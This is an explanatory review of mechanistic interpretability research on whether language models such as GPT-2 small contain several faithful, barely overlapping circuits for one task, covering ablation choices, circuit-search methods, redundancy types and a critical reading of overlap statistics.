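# Distributed redundancy in large language models: does one behaviour have many faithful circuits?

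## What is a circuit, and when is it faithful?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, but nobody writes down the procedure by which those weights turn a prompt into an answer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure by examining the network's internals. One of its main tools is the circuit, a small part of the network that researchers propose as sufficient for one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), traces the modern circuits programme to work published in 2020, which researchers later extended to language models.

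A network has distributed redundancy when several different parts of it can each do the same job. The idea matters for circuits because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found circuits for one behaviour in one model that share few of their connections. Whether this finding reflects the model or the way people look for circuits depends a good deal on what counts as a part of the network, what it means to switch the other parts off, and how well the remaining parts have to perform.

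### The residual stream as a graph

Nearly all the circuits discussed here come from transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this machinery that circuit research has used ever since. At every position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token. Every head and every MLP takes the current sum as its input, computes a vector from it and adds that vector back in. The final sum determines the prediction. For a model with one layer, two heads h₁ and h₂, and an MLP f, the whole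 computation is

x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + f(x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀)).

Each input is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Each term is an edge, a connection through which one component reads what an earlier one wrote. In the little model above, each of the two heads has one incoming edge (from the embedding), the MLP has three and the output has four, for a total of nine. A component in a late layer has an edge from every component in every earlier layer.

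GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which circuit researchers use more than any other model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Researchers usually count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, because the query and key determine which positions the head draws on and the value determines what it copies from them. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, the same figure given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

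The graph is slightly idealised. Real transformers rescale the sum before each component uses it, so removing one term also slightly changes the size of the others, and the usual formulas omit this step. Researchers also divide the model into units of different sizes, such as a head at a particular word or a single neuron, which makes their circuits hard to compare.

### The task everyone uses

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced indirect object identification, or IOI, which has become the field's standard test case. The prompts come in two name orders:

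- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

Both prompts should end with "Mary". A stands for the person who receives the drink, B for the person who gives it, and the last letter marks the answer. A mechanism that simply repeated the first name in the sentence would get every ABBA prompt right and every BABA prompt wrong, so using both orders would expose it.

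The usual score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw number a model gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities, and the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

They then traced the behaviour back from the output, by hand, to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass that information to the name-mover heads in the late layers, which makes the name movers copy the other name to the output instead of the repeated one. The 26 also include a few backup heads, whose effect on the output grows when the name movers are removed.

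### Switching off an edge

To check that a circuit suffices, one has to disable everything else, and there is no neutral way to do it. Hanna and colleagues write the operation as a sum. The input to a component becomes

Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ],

taken over all its incoming edges, where i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, z is the signal the edge carries on the current run, and z′ is a substitute. Everything turns on the choice of z′.

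Zero ablation sets a signal inside the model to zero. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over a reference set of prompts. Interchange ablation, also called resample ablation, replaces it with the signal the model produces on one different prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".

On the Mary prompt, the edge from a name-mover head to the output carries two pieces of information: that a name belongs here, and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation destroys both. Mean ablation keeps the first, which is the same in every prompt, and averages out the second. Interchange ablation also keeps the first, but replaces Mary with a name from the other prompt.

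The choice of ablation can decide whether an edge is in the circuit at all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer compiled with Tracr, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, the program outputs the share of preceding characters that are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the head uses it only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Interchange ablation therefore replaces this information with an identical copy, and the edge drops out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the information and the model fails, so the edge has to stay. With mean ablation done position by position, the edge would also drop out, since the average of a constant is that constant. Three search algorithms that used interchange ablation looked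 mediocre when compared with the zero-ablation circuit and perfect when compared with the interchange one.

Researchers disagree about which kind of ablation to use. Wang and colleagues called zero an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on a signal's usual average level, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that substitute signals still contain traces of useful information, so only zeros show what a circuit can do by itself. Miller and colleagues offer what seems a more sensible reading, that the two procedures test different tasks. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to produce "Mary", including whatever establishes that a name comes next, whereas mean and interchange ablation leave that background in place and test only how the model picks between the names.

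The dispute led to a second term, "sheaf". *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines a sheaf as a circuit that still performs the task when everything outside it is set to zero. An ordinary circuit need not be self-contained in this way. The original definition covers a choice of individual weights as well as edges, while Chen and colleagues use the term for edges alone. A set of edges that passes the sheaf test could still fail when interchange ablation fills the rest of the network with signals about Gary and Nora, so the sheaf test is not simply harder than the interchange test.

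### How close is close enough

A circuit is faithful if it keeps the full model's performance on a task within a stated tolerance. Chen and colleagues put this as an inequality:

score(circuit) ≥ score(full model) − ε.

If the full model is right on 99.3% of prompts and ε is five percentage points, any circuit that is right on at least 94.3% counts as faithful. Hanna and colleagues use a relative scale instead, (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on normal prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. The full model scores 1 on normal prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, and they aim for circuits that score at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. The hand-built IOI circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

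These measures can give different results for the same circuit. Accuracy on IOI measures only how often Mary's logit is higher than John's. A circuit that put Mary's logit 0.1 above John's on every prompt would score 100% for accuracy while keeping under 3% of the logit difference. So saying that two circuits are both faithful means little without naming the metric, and accuracy is an easy metric to score well on.

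An average score can also hide large differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues retested the hand-built IOI circuit and found that its score varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and that it did systematically better on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. When they tested the same circuit by ablating edges instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the names more strongly than the full model did.

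### Sufficient, necessary, minimal

A circuit is faithful if its edges are enough to perform the task, and necessary if the model can't perform the task without them. Researchers commonly check necessity with the complement test, which involves deleting the circuit, running the rest of the model and seeing whether performance falls to chance, about 50% when the choice is between two names. Yu and colleagues found an IOI sheaf that scored 100% alone, while its complement scored 49.2%.

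Wang and colleagues use a toy example to show why a circuit should be complete as well as faithful. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits with no parts in common, and it gets the answer if either one works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful, but neither is necessary, and an explanation that includes only one leaves out half the mechanism. Completeness requires that removing any set of parts from both the circuit and the model changes their performance by a similar amount. In the toy example, if the explanation includes only the first circuit, removing that circuit leaves nothing in the explanation, but the model still gets the answer. Their own IOI circuit passed this test when they removed parts at random or by type. However, a greedy search for damaging removals found sets for which the logit differences of the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original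 logit difference.

The complement test is a substitute that takes much less compute. If the complement fails, that shows only that the leftover edges can't do the task when they all run together. A subset of them might still succeed, because the leftovers can include parts that work against the right answer. For example, GPT-2 small has attention heads that lower the score of the name they attend to.

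A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues count a part as necessary if removing it changes the score after some other set of parts has already been removed. Every head in their circuit passed this test, though some changed the score by only about 1%. Later work more often reports only the share of edges kept. A small circuit isn't necessarily the smallest possible, or the only one of its size.

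### Measuring overlap

To compare two circuits, researchers divide the number of edges that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. This ratio, called the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared edges.

For example, two IOI sheaves from Chen and colleagues have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with 96 in common. Their union has 1,158 + 1,289 − 96 = 2,351 edges, so their IoU is 96 / 2,351, or 4.1%.

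Two sets of those sizes drawn at random from 32,491 edges would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges, for an IoU of 1.9%. The real pair shares about twice as much, which is still very little. The overlap expected by chance grows with the size of the sets, and two random sets that each held half of all the edges would have an IoU of 33%. Random sets are also a crude baseline, because a working circuit has to connect the input to the output and only 157 edges reach the output. Even circuits that do quite different things in between would probably share more edges than random sets do.

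### Finding a circuit

Nobody can test every subset of 32,491 edges, so each discovery method takes some shortcut.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a greedy search that works back from the model's output to its input. It replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. In one of the paper's experiments, the result depended on the order in which the edges were tested.

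Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use edge attribution patching (EAP) to estimate the effect of replacing each edge's signal, for all edges at once rather than one by one. EAP multiplies the change in each edge's signal by the gradient of the score, then keeps the top k edges. The estimates are rough, and on one task they correlated only weakly with the effects of real replacements (R² = 0.27). EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and normal prompts, which catches edges whose gradient is near zero at the normal prompt.

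Edge Pruning treats the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give each edge an adjustable switch that mixes the normal signal with the corrupted one. Gradient descent tunes these switches, which together form a learned mask, to keep the model's output intact with as few edges as possible. A final rounding step sets every switch fully on or off.

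DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, also learns a mask, but it replaces whatever the mask removes with zero, so it finds sheaves. Its objective rewards the right answer from the sheaf, a random guess from the complement, and few edges. If the complement performs near chance, that is therefore partly because the search optimized for it.

Yu and colleagues ran all of these except EAP-IG under zero ablation. On IOI, the ACDC circuit scored 51.6% and the EAP circuit 58.3%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while Edge Pruning and DiscoGP both reached 100%. This is good evidence that circuits from the older methods often can't do the task on their own, but weaker evidence that those circuits are wrong, because interchange ablation doesn't penalise dropping edges that only supply a constant background.

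Researchers who use these methods tend to write as if each task had one circuit. Hanna and colleagues describe a model's circuit for a task as "the minimal computation subgraph" that is faithful to its behaviour, and benchmarks often grade a new method by how much of one reference circuit it recovers. This assumes that each function of the network has a unique or nearly unique mechanism, which Chen and colleagues call the functional anisotropy hypothesis. None of the definitions above guarantees that a circuit is unique. Even if a circuit is faithful, small and free of idle parts, and its complement fails, the model can have other circuits for the same task. If it does, how much does finding one of them show about how the model does the task?

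## What kinds of redundancy could a network have?

Researchers use "redundancy" for at least four situations. A network can contain duplicates, which do the same job at the same time. It can contain a standby, which does nothing until another unit fails. It can add up many partial contributions whose total is more than the answer needs. It can also have two complete routes that compute the answer in different ways. Any of these can produce several faithful circuits for one behaviour, but only separate routes make those circuits different explanations of how the model normally gets its answer.

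### Ten small contributions

Suppose ten components each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and a score of 3 is enough to beat every other answer. Any three components are then sufficient and no two are, so the number of minimal sufficient sets is

10! / (3! × 7!) = 120.

Up to three of these sets can be mutually disjoint, with one component left over. For any set, 35 of the other 119 share nothing with it, 63 share one component and 21 share two, so the average IoU between two different sets is about 19%. No component is necessary, since the network still gets the answer after losing any seven.

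The network has only one mechanism, a sum, and each disjoint set is a sample of its terms. Someone who found three such sets might mistakenly report three mechanisms.

Much of the variety here comes from the scoring. Three components get the answer right but keep only 30% of the full score. If a circuit in the same network has to keep 85% of the score, it needs nine of the ten components. That leaves only ten minimal circuits, and any two of them have an IoU of 80%.

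The complement test has a similar effect. Removing three components leaves seven, which still produce the answer. The complement fails only if the circuit has at least eight components, and any two sets of eight out of ten share at least six. More generally, if adding components never hurts, two disjoint circuits can't both have failing complements, because each one's complement contains the other. If researchers do find two disjoint circuits whose complements both fail, a plain sum can't fully explain the behaviour. Some of the components left in each complement must interfere with the answer when they all run together.

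We should expect the effects of components in a transformer to add up by default, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this will often happen when several components push a model towards the same answer. Each component then has its own measurable effect, so removing components one at a time will find them.

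### Duplicates and standbys

Removing one component at a time works much less well for duplicates, because neither copy is necessary, as with the two identical circuits in Wang and colleagues' toy example. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller borrows their example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would break it.

If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's never hits the bottle, but it would have if Suzy hadn't thrown. This is preemption, and its counterpart in a network is a standby component. Suppose that in a toy network, component A adds 3 to the right answer's score, while component B adds nothing while A works and 3 once A is removed. A and B are then each a minimal sufficient set. The circuit consisting of B is faithful, but it describes a computation that the intact model never relies on, whereas every sufficient set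 in the ten-component sum is part of what the model normally does.

A perfect standby is also very hard to detect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model, and differ only after the main component is removed. In practice, a backup can be partly a standby and partly an ordinary contributor. The backup heads for IOI already add 0.57 to the logit difference in intact GPT-2 small, and they add 1.68 after the main name movers are removed.

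If a backup compensated perfectly, removing the main component would change nothing, so the main component would be hidden too. In practice, the main component usually stays visible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that backups tend to make up for only part of what is lost, about 70% in one earlier study.

Standbys were well documented by 2024, but Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown true duplicates, meaning components that have the same effect whether some or all of them are active, in a large language model. Looking for similar components doesn't seem to be a good way to find them. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) measures how well other parts of a transformer can absorb a component's effect, and compares this with the usual signs of redundancy. The correlation was 0.02 for similar attention patterns and −0.005 for similar weights.

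### Different routes to one answer

A network can solve the standard IOI prompt by picking the name that has appeared only once or by picking a name that differs from the last one mentioned. It could contain a separate circuit for each rule.

On standard prompts, the two routes would behave like duplicates under ablation. Removing either one would change nothing, removing both would break the behaviour, and each would work alone. One way to tell them apart is to use a prompt on which the rules give different results, such as "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to". Both names have appeared twice, so the first rule gives no answer, but the second still gives "Mary". Another way is to examine the intermediate signals, since only one route has to count how often each name occurs.

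Mueller describes a real case close to this in Pythia 70M, a small open language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2, 3. This looks like one behaviour but involves two mechanisms. One continues ordered sequences in general, and the other copies items from earlier lists in the same text. If an earlier list ran "3, 5, 8" and the new one begins "3, 5", copying gives 8 and counting gives 6. The case shows that one model can combine different algorithms for one answer, but not that either would be enough by itself.

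In 2001 the biologists Edelman and Gally drew a related distinction between redundancy, where identical parts do the same job, and degeneracy, where structurally different parts can do it. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares redundancy to a boat with two engines and degeneracy to a boat with sails and oars. *Networked buffering* points out that degenerate parts match in function under some conditions but not all. The same would be true of two routes that agree only on standard IOI prompts. Confusingly, *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed redundancy" among several other names for degeneracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies the idea to language-model circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. Circuits with different structures can still use the same algorithm,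 as two disjoint sets from the ten-component sum do.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The same distinctions apply inside a circuit, wherever one component reads from several earlier ones. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these junctions into three types. At an AND gate, the receiving component has its effect only if every incoming edge is intact. At an OR gate, one intact edge is enough. At an ADDER gate, each edge contributes part of the effect, and that part is lost if the edge is removed.

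They illustrate this with a tiny transformer. In a slightly simplified version, two attention heads each output 1, and another unit takes their sum, x, as input. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: ReLU(x)

With both heads on, x is 2 and the three gates output 1, 1 and 2. With one head on, they output 0, 1 and 1. With neither, they all output 0. The heads are the same for all three gates, so whether the heads are redundant depends on the unit that receives their output.

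Heimersheim and Nanda explain why no single test finds all the edges. Noising, which is interchange ablation on a normal prompt, tests whether a signal is necessary by checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether a signal is sufficient by running the corrupted prompt, restoring the signal from the normal prompt and checking whether the behaviour comes back.

Suppose A and B feed an AND gate. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising either one alone does nothing, because the other still carries its corrupted value. At an OR gate the results are reversed. Noising either one alone does nothing because the other is still intact, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Noising and denoising both find the edges of an ADDER gate.

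Most circuit-discovery methods use noising, so they tend to miss OR edges. EAP estimates each edge's effect while all the other edges are intact, so it finds no effect from either edge of an OR gate. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other. Edge Pruning also keeps one, and the starting values of its learned mask determine which. Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. Ten separate OR gates with two edges each would therefore give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits for one task.

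This scheme misses every component of the ten-component sum if one checks only whether the answer is right. Noising one component leaves nine, which is more than enough for the right answer, and denoising one gives a score of 1, which is too low. If one measures the score instead, all ten show up as ADDER edges.

### How common are OR gates?

To find the gates in a real model, Chen, Zhu and colleagues run each search method separately with noising and denoising, keeping about the same number of edges each time. They label an edge AND if only the noising circuit contains it, OR if only the denoising circuit does, and ADDER if both do.

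They checked the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component and measuring the effect on the model's output as a KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Removing one edge from a pair of AND edges reduced the pair's effect from 0.50 to 0.04 or less. For a pair of OR edges, the effect fell only from 0.28 to 0.27. For a pair of ADDER edges, it fell from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36, depending on which edge was removed.

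Gong and colleagues use a quantity that makes these patterns easy to compare, the interaction between two units:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing the first − damage from removing the second.

For the figures above, the interaction is −0.44 for the AND pair, +0.26 for the OR pair and +0.03 for the ADDER pair. A positive interaction means that each edge compensates for the loss of the other.

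The OR result is some evidence of the kind of duplication that Mueller said was missing. It is limited because the labels already depend on the effect of changing a single edge, so the check partly repeats the sorting. Comparing the labels with the known roles of heads in the IOI circuit gives better support. AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same job, such as several heads that detect the repeated name and feed one head that passes this information on. The three main name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate.

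Adding denoising also made the circuits more complete. In IOI circuits of 500 edges, removing the combined circuit lowered the model's accuracy by 23 percentage points more than removing the noising-only circuit when the search method was EAP, 12 points more with Edge Pruning and 2 points more with ACDC. EAP should gain the most, since it finds no OR edges with noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For Edge Pruning, though, the combined circuit is an average of two masks, which would reduce random variation anyway.

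The measured proportions depend heavily on the search method. In a combined IOI circuit of 1,000 edges, Edge Pruning found 605 ADDER edges, 222 AND edges and 173 OR edges. EAP found 433, 321 and 246, respectively. ACDC's counts were more even, between 259 and 429 for each type. The AND and OR counts aren't independent, because if two circuits are the same size, each must have the same number of edges that the other lacks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, where the receiving component responds only when exactly one input is active.

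If choosing between OR edges were the only source of alternative circuits, all the circuits would share their AND and ADDER edges. On the Edge Pruning figures, those make up 827 of 1,000 edges, so any two circuits would have an IoU of at least 83%. Even if the largest group in the ACDC circuit consisted of OR edges, the minimum would be 57%. The two IOI sheaves from Chen, Jin and colleagues have an IoU of 4.1%. The proportions are rough and the sheaves come from zero ablation, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is wide enough that OR gates alone probably can't account for it. Other possible explanations are spare capacity in sums, separate routes and the search itself.

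### What each test would show

Duplicates, a standby and two separate routes can all behave like an OR gate, and Heimersheim and Nanda explicitly treat backup heads as OR gates. Telling these kinds of redundancy apart takes several tests. The table gives the expected results for four ideal cases: two duplicates, a main unit with a perfect standby, the ten-component sum, and two routes that agree on the task's usual prompts.

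| Situation | Remove one | Remove several together | Run one alone | Effect in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | No change | Behaviour fails when both are gone | Works | Both are active and carry the same signal |
| Standby | No change, whichever unit is removed | Behaviour fails when both are gone | Works, because the standby takes over when the main unit is off | The main unit does all the work and the standby has no effect |
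| Sum of partial contributions | Answer stays right, score falls by a tenth | Answer stays right until eight are gone | Fails, but any three together work | Each component supplies a tenth of the score |
| Separate routes | No change on usual prompts, possible errors where the routes disagree | Behaviour fails when both are gone | Works on usual prompts | Both are active, with different intermediate signals |

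## Can one model yield several faithful circuits that barely overlap?

Chen and colleagues try to refute the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that a language model does each task with one mechanism, or nearly one. They see this assumption in benchmarks that score a circuit search method against a known circuit, and in those that favour the method that preserves task performance with the fewest components. They argue that rewarding the smallest circuit presumes that smaller and smaller circuits should approach a single answer.

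They propose instead that a model contains several faithful circuits for the same task, with little shared structure, and they call this the distributive dense circuit hypothesis. They support it with a theorem about when such circuits must exist and with searches in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

### A search with a price on reuse

Their method, Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion (OASR), is DiscoGP with one extra term in its objective. It keeps an adjustable number for each edge e, the logit l_e. At every step of the search it draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes a score:

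s_e = σ( (l_e − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how close the scores come to 0 or 1. If s_e is above 0.5, the edge is open for that step, and otherwise it carries zero. This noisy switch is called a Gumbel-sigmoid. The random term follows a logistic distribution, so the edge is open with probability σ(l_e). An edge with a logit of 0 is open half the time, and one with a logit of 3 is open 95% of the time. Because of the noise, the search tries many combinations of edges before the logits settle.

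Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that jumps from 0 to 1, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The method therefore runs the model with the hard switch but computes gradients as if it had used the smooth score s_e, a technique called the straight-through estimator.

The search minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

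- Fidelity is minus the log-probability that the masked model gives to the full model's answer.
- Completeness compares the complement's output with an even split between the possible answers. For IOI, it is lowest when the complement gives each name 50%.
- Sparsity is the sum of σ(l_e) over all edges, divided by the number of edges. This is the share of edges that the search expects to keep.
- Overlap is the same sum, with the same divisor, taken only over the edges of a sheaf R that an earlier search found.

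DiscoGP already has the first three terms. Together, the last two terms penalize keeping an edge outside R by λ_s σ(l_e) / |E| and keeping an edge inside R by (λ_s + λ_o) σ(l_e) / |E|, where |E| is the number of edges in the model. The penalty for reuse is higher but doesn't rule it out, so an edge that is very important to the task can stay in both sheaves. A pair found this way shows that two very different sheaves exist, but not how often an ordinary search would find them.

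### Two sheaves for IOI

The IOI prompts, such as "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", came from 15 sentence templates. Half the prompts were in ABBA order and half in BABA order. Chen and colleagues kept only prompts that GPT-2 small completes correctly.

The search produced the two sheaves described earlier, which have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, an IoU of 4.1%. Both got every prompt right. The complement of the smaller sheaf scored 46.2% and the complement of the larger one 45.8%, so either sheaf would have passed as the IOI circuit by the usual criteria.

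The complement scores are odd given how little the two sheaves overlap. The complement of the smaller sheaf still contains 1,193 of the larger sheaf's 1,289 edges. The larger sheaf does the task perfectly alone, yet 93% of its edges, combined with about 30,000 others, do no better than chance. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both sheaves, or the other edges override the right answer. The completeness loss may add to the effect, because the search can make the complement fail by including in the sheaf a few edges that many routes depend on.

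The two sheaves also have quite different numbers of edges entering the MLPs in the middle layers, and most of the edges they share are in the early layers. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the sheaves really are organised differently. The different counts do rule out the simplest kind of reshuffling, in which each edge is swapped for a neighbour in the same layer. But these counts don't show what the edges carry. The two sheaves could use different heads to pass on the same fact, that John has appeared twice.

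### How low is 4.1%?

The 4.1% overlap is about twice the 1.9% expected from random sets of the same sizes. Chen and colleagues also describe the overlap on their other tasks as close to chance, which seems too strong. Their sheaves for one grammar task, choosing "eyes" over "eye" after "This woman sees these", had an IoU of 5.8%. Two random sets would need about 3,560 edges each to overlap that much, but penalised sheaves for this task averaged 431 edges in a longer series of searches.

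The table gives their results for all nine tasks. Six of the tasks are individual contrasts from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In the Docstring task, the model has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. The accuracies and node overlaps are for the circuit pairs found with the penalty.

| Task | Accuracy of the two sheaves | Edge IoU with penalty | Edge IoU without penalty | Node IoU |
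|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| BLiMP | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 66.9% |
| "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Singular or plural noun | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 49.0% |
| The same, with an adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 67.2% |
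| The same, irregular with an adjective | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 71.8% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

Without the penalty, two searches that differ only in their random seed produce sheaves with an IoU of 18% to 26%. Random sets of the same average sizes would have an IoU of only 0.8% to 1.7%. The real overlap is 12 to 30 times as high, depending on the task, so the searches do find some of the same edges, but they are still far from converging on one circuit per task. Chen and colleagues warn that an overlap of about 20% is easy to mistake for stability with only a few seeds.

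An overlap of 20% looks even less like stability when compared with the overlap between different tasks. Yu and colleagues found that DiscoGP sheaves for different grammar tasks overlap by 15% to 21%, with sheaves for regular and irregular nouns sharing 21% of their edges. They concluded that similar tasks have similar sheaves. But two sheaves for regular nouns alone, from different seeds, have an IoU of only 22.8%. The two studies ran the search differently, since Yu and colleagues pruned individual weights as well as edges. Still, the edges that two searches both find may have little to do with the particular task, and could be ones that any working sheaf for a short English sentence needs.

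The penalised overlaps in the table also appear unusually low. The 4.1% pair seems to be the least-overlapping pair of IOI sheaves that Chen and colleagues found, and both of its sheaves are larger than any in their series of 20 penalised searches. The first two sheaves in that series have 918 and 949 edges and share 213, for an IoU of 12.9%. Across the nine tasks, the first two penalised sheaves overlap by 12% to 18%, with an average of 15%, compared with an average of 19% for the first two from the matching series without the penalty. The penalty therefore had only a modest effect in these series, and none on the singular-or-plural task. These more typical pairs overlap roughly 8 to 22 times as much as they would by chance.

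Node overlap is a more serious problem for the claim of distinct mechanisms. A node is a component such as an MLP or an attention head, with a head's inputs and output counted separately. The two IOI sheaves use 67.7% and 73.0% of all nodes, and their node IoU is 64.2%. Across tasks, node IoU ranges from 49% to 93%. The two sheaves therefore mostly pass information between the same components along different connections.

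Sheaves this spread out would share many nodes even by chance, so the node overlap doesn't show that their mechanisms are the same. Two random sets containing 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes would have an IoU of 54%. The objective counts edges and ignores nodes, so the search doesn't discourage a sheaf from including almost every component. But the overlap does limit what "distinct" can mean. If one sheaf connects a late head to three early heads and the other connects it to three different early heads that do the same job, their edge IoU is zero, even though most people would call them one mechanism.

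Chen and colleagues go further and say that the alternative sheaves are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which mostly become active after damage. The overlap experiments can't establish this because they test each sheaf with the rest of the network switched off, and a backup circuit that is inactive in normal runs would pass that test too. Testing the claim would require measuring what each sheaf's edges contribute in the intact model.

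### Twenty searches

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times per task, with and without the penalty, and counted the edges common to all 20 sheaves. For IOI in GPT-2 small the results were:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per sheaf | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Average accuracy of the complement | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| Edges in all 20 sheaves | 20 | 11 |
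| Edges in at least one sheaf | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Shared by all, divided by edges in any | 0.30% | 0.15% |

The results are similar for the other tasks, with 9 to 37 edges appearing in all 20 penalised sheaves and 17 to 50 in all 20 unpenalised ones. Chen and colleagues read this as evidence that more searching doesn't converge on a shared mechanism.

The final ratio in the table is weak evidence that the sheaves barely overlap, because it can only fall as sheaves are added. Each new sheaf can only remove edges from the common set and add edges to the total. If the sheaves were random sets of the same size, the expected number of edges common to all 20 would be zero to more than 20 decimal places. They share 11, which is surprisingly many by comparison, and Chen and colleagues reduced these to a three-edge sheaf that still gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right.

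The total number of edges used is more informative. Twenty random sets of 987 edges would cover about 15,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, but the 20 unpenalised sheaves cover only 6,560. The total also grows more slowly as sheaves are added. Only 82 of the 805 edges in the last unpenalised sheaf had not appeared in an earlier one. With the penalty, 141 of the last sheaf's 824 edges were new. About four in five of the model's edges were still unused at that point, so a random set would have consisted mostly of new edges. The sheaves look like different selections from a limited pool of perhaps a quarter of the network. This pattern fits better with many edges each carrying part of what the task needs, and a sheaf needing to include enough of them, than with 20 separate mechanisms.

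The sheaves remained fairly accurate. The worst penalised IOI sheaf was right on 98.8% of prompts, and the worst on any task was right on 82%. Completeness varied more than the averages suggest. For the "herself" or "himself" task, the complements of the 20 unpenalised sheaves scored from 27% to 74%, so some of those sheaves omitted edges that still favoured the right answer.

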